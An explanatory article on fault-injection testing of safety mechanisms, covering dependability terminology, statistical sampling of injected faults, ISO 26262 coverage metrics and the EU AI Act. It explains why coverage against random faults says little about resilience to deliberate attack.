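# Fault-injection testing of safety mechanisms: telling resilience to random failure from resilience to attack

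## What is fault injection, and why does the cause of a fault matter?

Fault injection is a way of testing computer systems by causing faults on purpose and observing the effects. Engineers may flip a bit in memory, disconnect a sensor, kill a program partway through its work or feed a component corrupted data. The technique dates from the 1970s, when testers shorted connections on circuit boards, and engineers now use it on vehicle brakes, medical devices, cloud services and systems built on AI models. Its main use is to check safety mechanisms, the parts meant to detect, contain or correct faults, or to bring the system to a safe state. Ordinary testing rarely exercises these parts. For example, a program that works correctly never crashes during its acceptance tests, so those tests never run the mechanism that should restart it after a crash.

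One of the simplest safety mechanisms is the watchdog, a timer that restarts a program, or switches a machine off, unless a message meaning "I am alive" arrives at regular intervals. A tester can cut the cable that carries the message and wait for the restart. This test can reveal that someone forgot to switch the watchdog on, which might otherwise go unnoticed until the program dies. But a watchdog acts only when the message stops arriving. If an attacker breaks into the machine, stops the control program and sends the message in its place, the timer starts afresh each time and no restart follows. Cutting the cable would not reveal this problem, however many times the test was repeated.

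A designer's mistake can have the same result as the forgery. If a separate timer routine sends the message, instead of the control program itself, the healthy signal continues after the control program has hung. This accident requires both the mistake and an event that hangs the program, and an engineer can at least try to estimate how often the two coincide. An attacker looks for any condition that the watchdog cannot detect and then brings it about. For a tester, this is the difference between a random fault, whose place and time no one selects and which a probability distribution can describe, and a deliberate fault, whose place, time, content or combination an attacker selects.

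### Fault, error, failure

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, which grew out of committee work that began in 1980. They define a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error.

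A particle strikes a memory cell in a brake controller (the fault) and the stored bit changes (the error). If the controller then reads the bit and applies the wrong braking force, the driver experiences a failure. Many errors never cause a failure, because the program overwrites the bit before reading it or never uses it. Faults can also lie dormant, as when a wrong line of code does nothing until some input causes the program to execute it.

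Whether something counts as a fault, an error or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. When a component fails, its failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it, and the chain starts again at that level. Safety mechanisms sit at different points along this chain, and each checks only what passes through that point.

| Safety mechanism | How it works | A fault that exercises it |
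|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Extra check bits accompany each stored word; common codes correct one flipped bit and detect two | Flip one stored bit |
| Paired processors (lockstep) | Two processors run the same instructions and a circuit raises an alarm when their results differ | Corrupt a value in one of the two |
| Majority voter | Three or more channels compute the same answer and the voter passes on the one that most of them give | Make one channel return a wrong answer |
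| Watchdog | A timer restarts or stops a program when its regular message fails to arrive | Kill the program |
| Runtime monitor | A separate program compares the system's behaviour with stated limits and steps in when the behaviour leaves them | Issue a command outside the limits |
| Guardrail on an AI model | A filter checks what goes into the model or comes out of it and blocks what a policy forbids | Put forbidden text in the output, or make the filter time out |

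Each mechanism in the table depends on an assumption about which faults will occur. Paired processors reveal a fault through a difference between them, so a fault that changes both in the same way goes undetected. A voter works as long as most channels are correct. More generally, Avižienis and colleagues state that the classes of fault a design can tolerate depend on its fault assumption, and that redundancy helps only to the extent that a single cause does not affect all the redundant parts. The mechanisms can also fail themselves. They can raise a false alarm, or fail to raise one when the system has lost a function, so designers sometimes replicate the voter or add a checker that checks itself.

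### Sorting faults by cause

The 2004 paper sorts faults along eight two-way distinctions. A fault arises during development or during use, inside the system or outside it, from nature or from people, in hardware or in software. It is malicious or not, intended or not, the result of accident or of incompetence, permanent or transient. These distinctions allow 256 combinations, but most make no sense (a natural fault cannot be intended, for example), and Avižienis and colleagues keep 31 as likely. Six of these are malicious and five are natural. The other twenty come from people who meant no harm, so bad luck and sabotage are not the only causes of faults.

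Malicious faults are either malicious logic, such as a Trojan horse that a developer plants in the code or a virus that arrives later, or intrusion attempts. Intrusion attempts can be physical as well as digital. An intruder may disturb the power supply, apply radiation or heat a component. In the paper's example, a person heats a memory chip with a hairdryer to cause memory errors that open a way past the software's security checks. A broken cooling fan could also flip bits in that chip, and they would look the same, but the fault would be classed as non-malicious.

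Avižienis and colleagues also call a fault "deliberate" when the intention is harmless, for instance when a developer knowingly leaves out a protection to save money or an operator breaks a procedure to cope with an emergency. In security testing, it is more useful to limit the word to faults that an attacker has selected, which correspond to what the 2004 paper calls malicious faults.

A single incident often involves both malicious and non-malicious faults. An external fault can usually do harm only if the system already has a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets the external one through. The typical software vulnerability is an unintentional programming mistake, such as a missing check on the length of an input. The 2004 paper compares an intrusion that exploits such a mistake with radiation that "exploits" a lack of shielding. Testing for random failure can therefore also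 help against attack, because once someone repairs a missing check that a tester found by accident, an attacker can no longer exploit it. It is harder to draw a conclusion from a test that finds nothing.

The paper classes fault injection as a way to test fault-tolerance mechanisms. It mentions penetration testing, in which testers play the intruder, as a way to verify that a system cannot do more than its specification allows. It also reports that experts at the time considered it infeasible or uninformative to evaluate security against intentional faults, because this had no accepted basis in probability theory. It says the same about evaluating safety with respect to accidental development faults, most of which are in software.

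### Random hardware, systematic software

Hardware wears out, and outside disturbances such as particle strikes can also cause faults. Nobody can predict which memory cell the next particle will strike, but across a large fleet of identical chips the number of strikes per hour is stable enough to measure, so engineers can assign such faults a rate and use it in calculations. These faults are called random because nobody can predict them individually and nobody chooses where they occur, though each strike has a definite physical cause.

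A software defect, by contrast, exists in every copy of the program, and the same input in the same internal state produces the same error every time. Engineers call such faults systematic. Hardware has them too, since a design mistake in a processor is present in every chip of that model, and manufacturers publish lists of these mistakes. Only the triggering of a systematic fault looks random. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the defects that remain in large software systems are "elusive", meaning that only a rare combination of internal state and outside requests triggers them and testers struggle to reproduce them. Their effects look so much like those of a passing hardware disturbance that the paper classes both as intermittent faults.

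When a rare combination of conditions triggers a defect by accident, a system that notices the error can go back to an earlier state and try again. The second attempt often succeeds because the combination has passed. If a defect responds to the same conditions every time, retrying doesn't help, and neither does running two identical channels, because both will go wrong together. The usual remedy is to have separate teams design and write the channels.

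An attacker can deliberately supply the rare combination of conditions that triggers a defect. Suppose only one value of a 32-bit input triggers it. Inputs drawn uniformly at random will hit that value about once in 4.3 billion tries, but someone who has read the code can hit it on the first try and again after every restart. An estimate of how often the defect causes trouble that assumes random inputs is therefore worthless once an attacker chooses them.

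### Parts that stop and parts that mislead

Faulty components also differ in how they behave. A component that stops is the easiest kind to handle, because the components around it can detect this and continue without it. A watchdog or a spare is often enough protection. A component that keeps running and gives different, plausible answers to different observers is much harder to handle.

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease illustrated this second kind of fault with a story about generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, while traitors among them try to prevent agreement. Such behaviour has been called a "Byzantine fault" ever since. Their main result is that, when traitors can misreport the messages they pass on, the loyal generals can reach agreement if and only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total.

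Three computers cannot reliably agree on a value if one of them may send different values to the others. Suppose computer A reports a temperature of 20 degrees to B and 90 degrees to C. When B and C compare the values they received, B cannot tell whether A sent two different values or C is misreporting the one it got. Adding a fourth computer solves this. The three receivers exchange the values they received and take the majority, or a fixed default if there is none, so the healthy ones always end up with the same value. In general, tolerating f Byzantine components takes at least 3f + 1 components. The number is lower for components that merely stop. Roxana Geambasu's lecture slides for a Columbia University course on distributed systems give 2f + 1 copies for f simultaneous stops.

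The mathematics applies whether or not the traitors are malicious, and the paper's abstract refers to "malfunctioning components". A worn output can settle at a voltage halfway between 0 and 1, so that one receiver reads a 0 and another reads a 1 from the same wire. Michael notes in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, that hardware failures cause aberrant behaviour as well as crashes, and that cosmic rays flip bits at random. Teaching slides from the University of Toronto list firmware bugs, corrupted network packets and concurrency bugs among the causes, along with malicious behaviour such as sending messages under another node's identity and colluding with other malicious nodes.

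"Byzantine" describes how a component behaves, while "malicious" describes why it behaves that way. A proof that a system tolerates Byzantine faults also covers attacks, since it allows the faulty components to do anything at all, but only if there are at most f of them. It doesn't establish how many components an attacker can take over. If all four computers run the same software, a single vulnerability may let an attacker take over all four, and the proof no longer applies. The cause of a fault therefore matters because it affects how likely it is that more than f components will be faulty at once. Four outputs wearing out in the same hour would be an extraordinary coincidence, but an attacker who has broken into one computer may need little extra effort to break into the other three.

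### The same line in EU law

European legislators drew a similar distinction in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 15 covers "high-risk" systems, which include certain uses of AI, such as remote biometric identification, and certain AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The European Commission's *Article 15* page, in a version that predates the 2026 amendments, puts the requirements for resilience to faults and resilience to attack in separate paragraphs.

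Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. It names technical redundancy as one means, including backup and fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. The measures it lists instead address manipulated training data, manipulated pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. A backup system is the natural way to meet paragraph 4, but it does little to meet paragraph 5 if the same manipulated input also defeats the backup.

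The legal distinction between faults and attacks differs slightly from the engineers'. Avižienis and colleagues count operators and administrators who exceed their rights as intruders, whereas paragraph 5 refers to unauthorised third parties, a phrase that fits an employee with a valid login poorly. Article 15 does not prescribe fault injection or any other test. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, but that sentence does not mention cybersecurity. Even so, a provider that has tested only with randomly chosen faults has some evidence for paragraph 4 and almost none for paragraph 5.

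These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow establishment of national authorities, and again lists poor robustness and vulnerability to third-party attacks as separate risks. The regulation also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the Act mostly does not apply directly. Requirements corresponding to Article 15 will therefore have to come through machinery law for an AI system that stops a robot arm when a person comes too close.

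## What does a random fault-injection campaign measure?

A random campaign estimates coverage, the probability that a safety mechanism handles a fault correctly, given that the fault occurs. Engineers can't measure coverage by waiting for real faults, because these are too rare. In *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* (2015), Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk used error rates from three large studies of memory chips to estimate the chance that a bit flips while a program runs. For a program that runs for one second and uses one megabyte of memory, it is about 1 in 7.5 trillion. A campaign therefore causes faults artificially and counts how many of them end in failure.

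### The steps of a campaign

The tester begins with a fault model, the stated set of faults to inject. *On the Effective Use of Fault Injection*, by Piper, Winter and colleagues, characterises a fault model by where the fault strikes, what it does and when it happens. Schirmeier and colleagues use one of the simplest models, in which each fault flips a single bit in main memory. Every bit is equally likely to flip at every moment, and flips are independent.

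The fault model determines the fault space, which for memory faults is a grid with one column for each processor cycle and one row for each bit. At a billion cycles per second, the one-second program's grid has about 8.4 × 10¹⁵ points. Running the program once for each point would take around 266 million years of processor time. The grid leaves out runs in which two bits flip. Schirmeier and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the probability of two independent flips in one run is below 1 in 10²⁶. This argument assumes the flips are independent, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can flip one bit on purpose and may be able to flip a second.

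The tester next chooses a workload, which is the program and inputs that run during fault injection. It should resemble real operation, since a brake controller that sits idle during the test will survive many faults that would be dangerous on the road. The tester runs the workload once without faults and records the output as a reference. This reference is useful only if the program behaves identically each time, so a simulator has to replay outside events, such as timer signals, at the same cycle in every run.

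The tester then draws points at random from the grid. For each point, the simulator runs the workload from the beginning, pauses at the chosen cycle, flips the chosen bit and lets the program continue. The tester compares the result with the reference run and assigns it to one of a few classes. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Outcome | What the tester observes | Runs out of 10,000 |
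|---|---|---|
| No effect | The output matches the reference and no alarm goes off | 8,500 |
| Detected | The mechanism corrects the error or brings the system to a safe state | 1,200 |
| Silent wrong result | The output differs and no alarm goes off | 200 |
| Crash or hang | The program stops early or never finishes | 100 |

Testers usually estimate coverage as 1 − F/n, where F is the number of failures and n the number of injections. If wrong results and crashes both count as failures, coverage here is 1 − 300/10,000, or 97%. This figure measures how well the whole system tolerates bit flips, and it includes 8,500 runs in which the flipped bit had no effect because the program overwrote it or never used it. The mechanism handled 1,200 of the other 1,500 faults, so its own coverage is 80%. A tester could also reasonably count crashes as handled if a watchdog reliably restarts the program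 and a short outage does no harm. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states what counted as a failure and which faults went into the total.

### Ways of causing the fault

Early testers exposed hardware to radiation sources. This produces realistic faults, but it is expensive, and the tester cannot choose where or when a particle strikes or repeat a particular fault to study it. Other physical methods force false signals onto a chip's pins or disturb its circuits with electromagnetic interference.

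In *Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques*, Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues (2003) applied all three physical methods and software injection to MARS, a prototype computer system for real-time control. Its nodes are supposed to send either correct messages, no messages, or messages that a receiver can recognise as wrong. One node received the faults while an identical node ran the same program as a reference, and a third node compared their messages. The program's task was to keep a ball rolling around a tilting plane, with simulated camera data in place of a real ball. When the node receiving the faults detected an error or its messages differed from the reference node's, the third node cut the faulty node's power, and a workstation reloaded it for the next run.

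Arlat and colleagues would have preferred to compare injected faults with real ones, but data on real faults are hard to collect in quantity, so they compared injection methods with each other instead. If two methods cause the same errors, testers can use the more convenient one. If they cause different errors, each covers something that the other misses. Agreement between methods doesn't prove that either resembles what happens in the field.

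Simulation gives the tester full control and can be used before any hardware exists. However, Piper and colleagues argue that a simulator cannot represent real-time behaviour accurately enough for a thorough test of mechanisms that depend on timing, such as a monitor that checks whether a task finishes within its time budget.

With software injection, the tester runs the real program and corrupts it from within. They can flip a bit through a debugger, change a line of code to imitate a programmer's mistake, pass an invalid value to a function, suppress a call or kill a process. Piper and colleagues built such a tool for AUTOSAR, a standard software architecture for cars, and used it on a commercial product's timing monitors. They found a defect, which the supplier acknowledged and fixed.

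Finding that defect did not require any statistics. Schirmeier and colleagues distinguish this use of fault injection from measurement. A tester looking for defects in a mechanism can inject faults that would hardly ever occur, because a single failure is enough to reveal a defect, but a tester estimating coverage has to match the real distribution of faults in place and time. Matching that distribution is easier for particle strikes, whose rate engineers can measure, than for programmers' mistakes, so a coverage percentage obtained by altering code deserves more caution.

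### How many injections are enough?

When Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues published *Statistical Fault Injection* in 2009, random selection was already common practice, but according to them articles never quantified the confidence in the results. They proposed this formula for the number of injections:

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p)))

N is the number of possible faults, and e is the acceptable margin of error. p is the expected share of faults with the outcome of interest, such as failure. t depends on the desired confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. A tester who has no estimate of p can set it to 0.5, which maximizes p(1 − p) and so gives the largest sample size.

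The formula follows from how much a measured share varies by chance. In n random injections, the standard deviation of the measured share is √(p(1 − p)/n). Setting t times this value equal to the margin e gives n = t²p(1 − p)/e². The formula's other terms reduce the sample when it would be a noticeable part of the fault space. A margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence requires 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01², or 9,604 injections.

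A fault space of 10,000 faults would need about 4,900 injections. One with 40 million faults would need 9,602, and larger spaces need barely more, so a few thousand runs can give a useful estimate even for a grid with quadrillions of points. Halving the margin of error to half a percentage point takes four times as many injections.

One percentage point is also a coarse margin for a good safety mechanism. A campaign with this margin may not distinguish a mechanism that misses 0.05% of faults from one that misses 0.5%. If a campaign finds no failures, the tester can set a tighter limit. If a share q of all faults caused failures, the chance of seeing none in n independent injections would be (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 9,604 injections without a failure, the tester can state with 95% confidence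 that at most 0.031% of faults cause failures. Showing that the share is at most 0.01% takes about 30,000 injections without a failure, and showing that it is at most 0.0001% takes about 3 million.

This limit is a share of faults, but safety engineers usually need failures per hour. If faults strike the system 1,000 times in a billion hours, the limit corresponds to at most 0.31 failures in that time. The result holds only if future faults come from the same fault space, with the same probabilities, as the injected ones. A different workload can break this condition, and so can a kind of fault that the model left out. At a share of 0.031%, the one-second program's grid could still contain up to about 2.6 trillion points where a flip causes failure, and these matter far more if an attacker can choose which point to hit.

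### An average over unequal parts

The formula gives the precision of an overall average, but engineers often want to know which part of a system is weakest. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues studied this problem in two small image classifiers in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* (2023). They fixed each bit of each stored weight at 0 and then at 1, which took 17 million injections over 37 days for ResNet-20 and 141 million over 54 days for MobileNetV2. They could then compare any sample with the complete result.

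For ResNet-20, the formula gave a sample size of 16,625 injections for a 1% margin of error at 99% confidence. These were spread over the whole network, and only 27 fell in the first layer. The average margin for individual layers was therefore 1.57% instead of 1%, and for MobileNetV2 it was 3.28%. Ruospo and colleagues accept such a sample as a measurement of the whole network, but not as a way to find its most vulnerable layer or bit. To find those, they sampled each bit position in each layer separately, with more injections where a changed bit alters the weights more. On ResNet-20 this took 207,837 injections and reduced the average margin to 0.08%.

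Garg and Sonavane, in *Methodology for Efficient Fault Injection using Random Sampling*, describe a car chip with about 40 million possible faults. They calculated a margin of ±1.19 points for a random sample of 3,600 faults, but three such samples gave coverage of 86.8%, 84.7% and 79.7%. They attribute the differences to the uneven spread of faults over the chip's parts. This explanation is incomplete, because the margin already allows for the unevenness that random drawing produces, and chance alone would almost never put two samples of this size seven points apart. More likely, the samples or the test programs differed in a way the calculation did not include.

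Garg and Sonavane then allocated faults to each part in proportion to its failure rate, which brings the sample closer to the faults that occur in use. Coverage in three new samples ranged from 92.1% to 95.8%, which is still wider than the stated margin. In the sample with 95.8% overall, coverage of the display circuits was only 75%.

The more recent *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) aims to get the same precision from fewer injections into neural networks. Flipping the same bit can make one stored number enormous and leave another close to zero, so for each layer and bit position, the method divides the stored values into intervals within which a flip changes the value by a similar amount. This requires only arithmetic on the values, without running the network with faults.

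The number of injections in each interval is proportional to W√(r(1 − r)), where W is the share of values that fall in the interval during normal operation and r is a risk score between 0 and 1 based on how far a flip moves the value. The square root is largest at r = 0.5, so most injections go to common intervals where the outcome is hard to predict. To keep this uneven allocation from distorting the average, the method multiplies the failure rate measured in each interval by W and adds up the results.

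Bires and colleagues tested the method on the intermediate values of ResNet8, another small image classifier, for which they could also inject all 9.4 million possible faults. The method needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, compared with 740,354 injections and more than seven hours for the method of Ruospo and colleagues. The average errors stayed within the 1% target. For stored weights, the reduction ranged from 6 to 18 times across three networks. On larger image classifiers they could not check exhaustively, so they could only confirm that the methods agreed with each other.

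All these figures are based on a fault model in which bits flip one at a time and independently. Bires and colleagues acknowledge that real hardware faults may change several bits together or cluster in time and place, but they don't study how realistic the fault model is. Better sampling reduces the work needed to produce an estimate, but it can't correct for real faults that the model leaves out.

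### Coverage in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, expresses coverage as figures that an auditor can check. It strongly recommends fault injection to confirm that safety mechanisms work correctly and effectively, though Piper and colleagues complain that it offers very little guidance on designing and running the experiments. According to *From Safety Analyses to Experimental Validation of Automotive Embedded Systems*, the standard calls for fault injection from the very early phases of development.

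In the standard, "diagnostic coverage" is the share of a hardware part's failure rate that a safety mechanism detects or controls. Two further metrics combine this coverage with the parts' failure rates, and they depend on whether faults are dangerous at once or only later. A single-point fault can cause a dangerous failure by itself in a part that no mechanism protects. A residual fault can do the same in a protected part because the mechanism misses it. A latent fault does no harm until another fault joins it. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* describes it as a multiple-point fault that is neither detected by a safety mechanism nor perceived by the driver within a set interval.

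The single-point fault metric is the share of the total failure rate that does not come from single-point or residual faults. The latent fault metric is the share of this remaining failure rate that does not come from latent faults.

Suppose a pair of processors and their supporting circuits have a combined failure rate of 100 faults per billion hours. The processors account for 90 of these, and the circuit that compares their outputs detects 99%, which leaves 0.9 residual faults. A clock that both processors share accounts for 2, which are single-point faults because nothing monitors the clock. The single-point fault metric is therefore 1 − 2.9/100, or 97.1%. The remaining 8 faults disable the comparing circuit. If a self-test at start-up finds half of them, 4 stay latent and the latent fault metric is 1 − 4/97.1, or 95.9%.

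Fault injection can supply the 99% for the comparing circuit and the 50% for the self-test, but the failure rates have to come from elsewhere. Testing the self-test requires a fault in the safety mechanism itself, so corrupting a processor is not enough. A white paper by Siemens, which sells verification software, describes injecting one fault to activate the safety mechanism and another into the mechanism to see whether it still works. According to the paper, the standard doesn't require testing more than two faults together unless the architecture gives a reason to.

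In the first edition of the standard's hardware part, ISO (2011) made the annex on the metrics normative (binding) but the annex on evaluating diagnostic coverage only informative. Two companies can therefore calculate the metrics in the same way from coverage figures they obtained very differently. The metrics also deal only with random hardware failures, as *Whose Fault Is It* explains, so a high value is no evidence about software defects or deliberate faults.

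### Wrong numbers from honest campaigns

Shortcuts that save testing time can lead to mistakes in calculating coverage. If a program writes a byte to memory and reads it several cycles later, flipping a given bit at any moment in between has the same effect, so one experiment can represent all of those flips. Testers can also skip every flip that the program will overwrite before reading. Schirmeier and colleagues give an example with 12 cycles and 9 bits, or 108 possible flips. It needs only eight experiments, each representing seven flips. If four of the eight end in failure, coverage looks like 50%. But those four represent 28 of the 108 possible flips, so the correct coverage is 74.1%.

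In a real test program called SYNC2, leaving out these weights changed the measured coverage from 87.07% to 53.83%. Sampling from the reduced list of experiments instead of the full grid is a related mistake. It gives a byte that sits in memory for a million cycles the same chance of selection as one that sits there for two, although a particle is far more likely to hit the first.

Schirmeier and colleagues consider comparisons by coverage an even more serious problem, and demonstrate it with a tiny program that prints "Hi". The program runs for eight cycles and uses 16 bits, so its grid has 128 points. Of these, 48 lead to failure, which gives a coverage of 62.5%. They then add four do-nothing instructions at the start. The grid grows to 192 points, the same 48 lead to failure, and coverage rises to 75% although the program is no safer.

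Some researchers exclude faults in bits that the program never uses, which would remove the extra percentage points. But if the added instructions read the two bytes and discard the result, the program technically uses the faulty bits, and coverage is 75% again.

The same thing happened with a real protection method that adds checksums and duplicate data. It raised the coverage of SYNC2 from 87.07% to 98.76%, but the protected version ran for 32 times as many cycles and used almost twice as much memory, so its grid was about 61 times larger. The share of points that led to failure fell by a factor of about ten, but the number of such points rose from 85.5 million to 502 million. Under a constant rate of particle strikes, the protected program would fail almost six times as often. The method did work on another program, BIN_SEM2, where it cut the number of failing points by a factor of about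 1,600 and hardly changed the running time.

Schirmeier and colleagues therefore recommend comparing two versions of a program by their absolute number of failing points, which a tester can estimate by multiplying the failure share in a sample by the size of the grid. This number accounts for the fact that a larger grid has more opportunities for particle strikes. Coverage is still meaningful for a single fixed system with a fixed workload.

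The level at which the tester injects faults can also distort a comparison. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions* (Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues, 2024) compared three techniques that protect neural networks by limiting the range of their intermediate values, and applied each to three image classifiers. One set of campaigns changed bits in the networks' weights. Another worked at the level of processor instructions and imitated permanent defects in a graphics chip's registers and arithmetic units.

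Faults in the weights never caused a crash or hang, but up to 47.5% of the register faults did. Weight faults silently changed the network's answer in at most 10% of injections, compared with up to 31% for instruction-level faults. On the ResNet18 network, two of the protection techniques increased the share of instruction-level faults that silently changed the answer.

Esposito and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the techniques changes completely with the level of injection. However, they report opposite winners for MobileNetV2 in the results section and the conclusion, so their paper is a poor guide to which technique to choose. They also argue that instruction-level results are closer to reality because the injection is closer to the hardware, but they did not check either set of results against chips with real defects. Part of the difference may arise because the two campaigns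 inject different faults, as a damaged memory cell can corrupt a weight while every register works. An engineer choosing between protection techniques would need to know which of these faults the product is likely to suffer, and neither campaign measures that.

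## Why does resilience to random faults not show resilience to attack?

Let F be the set of faults that defeat a safety mechanism, and let P be the probability distribution of natural faults. A random campaign estimates P(F), the probability that a natural fault defeats the mechanism. If coverage is 97%, P(F) is 3%.

An attacker needs only one member of F that they can bring about, however small P(F) is. Suppose only one of the 8.4 × 10¹⁵ points in the one-second program's grid defeats the mechanism. A campaign of 9,604 random injections has about one chance in 870 billion of hitting it. The tester will almost certainly see no failures and will conclude, correctly, that natural faults hardly ever defeat the mechanism. But someone who has studied the program and can flip that bit at that moment will defeat the mechanism on every try.

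P(F) is an average over all faults, weighted by how often each occurs, while resistance to attack depends on the worst fault the attacker can cause. More injections make the average more precise, but they reveal the worst case only once the tester has tried every fault available to the attacker. For a grid of this size, the alternative to trying them all is to prove that the mechanism handles every one.

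### From natural faults to an attacker's faults

Real attackers often miss, so a probability distribution can describe their faults too. Call this distribution Q. If no fault is more than M times as likely under Q as under P, then adding up the probabilities of all the faults in F gives

Q(F) = Σ Q(x) ≤ Σ M·P(x) = M·P(F)

where both sums run over the faults x in F. M expresses how much better than chance the attacker's aim is. If 9,604 injections without a failure have limited P(F) to 0.031%, an attacker with M = 10 has at most a 0.31% chance of success per attempt. From an M of about 3,200 the bound reaches 100% and gives no information, since no probability exceeds 100% anyway.

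An attacker needs little skill to reach an M of 3,200. If an attacker can confine the faults to a share s of the fault space, and hits at random within that share, M is 1/s. In the one-second program, an attacker who can time the flip to within a window of 0.3 milliseconds narrows the fault space by a factor of more than 3,200, even with no control over which bit flips. An attacker who can pick a single point has an M of 8.4 × 10¹⁵.

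The attack may still fail beyond this limit, because the bound allows for the worst case, in which all of F lies inside the region the attacker can hit. That region may contain no defeating faults at all, but the random campaign no longer provides evidence of that.

The chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If the chance of success per attempt is at most q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is at most 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. The table shows this bound for a P(F) of 0.031%.

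| The attacker's aim | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better than chance (M = 1) | 0.031% | 3.1% | 95.5% |
| M = 10 | 0.31% | 26.7% | over 99.9% |
| M = 100 | 3.1% | 95.7% | over 99.9% |

An attacker in the first row does not aim and only causes faults more often than nature does. If natural faults strike a system 1,000 times in a billion hours, 10,000 of them take ten billion hours to occur. An attacker who can disturb the chip once a second can cause that many in less than three hours. Coverage that is ample for a safety case can therefore protect poorly even against untargeted attacks, unless the device locks itself or shuts down after a few detected faults.

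The bound also requires P to give a nonzero probability to every fault the attacker can cause. A grid of single flips gives zero probability to runs with two flips, so no finite M relates the grid to an attacker who can cause two flips in one run.

Many attacks have no counterpart among hardware faults. In *Fault Injection Analysis for Automotive Safety and Security*, C V, Mouallem and Mazzawi give the example of a car's headlamps. (The three work for Optima Design Automation, which sells fault-simulation software.) A safety engineer considers what happens if the signal from the light switch is lost or the camera that controls the lamps sends a wrong signal. An attacker might take over the navigation unit through its mobile connection and send the lamps a command to switch off. The command is well-formed, so the lamp controller carries it out, with every circuit in working order. Flipping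 bits in the controller at random, even millions of times, would not test for this.

### A checksum that catches accidents

Checksums show how much the average case and the worst case can differ. A common checksum is the 32-bit cyclic redundancy check (CRC). The sender treats the message as a binary number, divides it by a fixed divisor using arithmetic without carries, and appends the 32-bit remainder. The receiver repeats the division and rejects the message if the remainders differ.

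The CRC has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible remainders. When noise scrambles a long stretch of the message, the damaged message's remainder is effectively picked at random from these, so the CRC fails to detect about one such corruption in 4.3 billion. With a well-chosen divisor, it detects every burst of damage that spans at most 32 bits.

None of this protects against an attacker who edits the message on purpose. The divisor is public and the calculation involves no secret, so the attacker can compute the remainder for the new message and append it. The receiver will always find a match. In the terms of the bound, P(F) is 1/2³², but the attacker always picks the one remainder out of 2³² that fits, so M is 2³² and M·P(F) is 1.

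A message authentication code closes this gap by including a secret key, shared by the sender and receiver, in the calculation. Without the key, no known practical method of finding the right value for an altered message is better than guessing. Each guess at a 32-bit code has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right. Designers usually choose longer codes because an attacker may be able to guess many times.

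A tester who corrupts long stretches of messages at random can't tell a CRC from a 32-bit authentication code, because each misses about one corruption in 4.3 billion. The CRC is slightly better on short bursts because it catches them all. Only an attempt to forge a message separates the two. Random corruption would also never expose two limits of the authentication code. It accepts old messages that an attacker recorded and sends again, if they lack a counter or a time, and it accepts anything from an attacker who has taken over the sender, because the sender holds the key.

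### A voter and the faults its channels share

For a voter, everything depends on whether the channels fail separately. Suppose three channels compute the same value, each is wrong with probability p = 10⁻⁴ on a given occasion, and the system fails whenever at least two are wrong. If the channels fail independently, the probability of failure is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸

The first term covers the three ways exactly two channels can be wrong, and the second covers the case where all three are wrong. The voter makes the system more than 3,000 times as reliable as a single channel.

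In practice, channels often share a power supply, a clock, a cooling fan or a piece of software, and a fault in the shared part can make several of them fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A simple model assumes that a fixed fraction of each channel's failures, often written β, comes from causes that affect all the channels at once. If β is 5%, the probability that a shared cause brings the system down is 0.05 × 10⁻⁴, or 5 × 10⁻⁶. Independent failures add only about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The system is about 170 times as likely to fail as in the first calculation, although each channel is as reliable as before.

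Adding more channels hardly helps. With five channels and a majority vote, the probability of failure would be about 10⁻¹¹ if the channels failed independently, but shared causes would keep it at 5 × 10⁻⁶. It helps more to find and remove the shared causes, for instance by giving each channel its own power supply.

Injecting faults into one channel at a time gives no estimate of β, because the voter will outvote the faulty channel in every run and the tester will record 100% coverage. To learn anything about common causes, the tester has to inject faults into the parts the channels share. Estimating β from the results also requires knowing how often those parts fail in use.

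If an attacker can reach a part that the channels share, p and β no longer matter, because once the first channel has failed, the others are almost certain to fail too. The system is then about as secure as that one part. An attacker can also get around redundancy without a shared part. C V and colleagues describe an attack that defeats the comparison between two copies of an encryption circuit by causing the same fault in both. A safety engineer can reasonably neglect this case because two particles would almost never strike matching places, but a security engineer has to assume that someone will try it.

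### When random results do count against an attacker

Calculations like these can overstate what attackers can do. A person with a pulse generator can't choose exactly which bit to disturb in which cycle, and the faults caused by an attacker with poor control are closer to random. A good result from a random campaign should therefore be some evidence of resilience to such an attacker.

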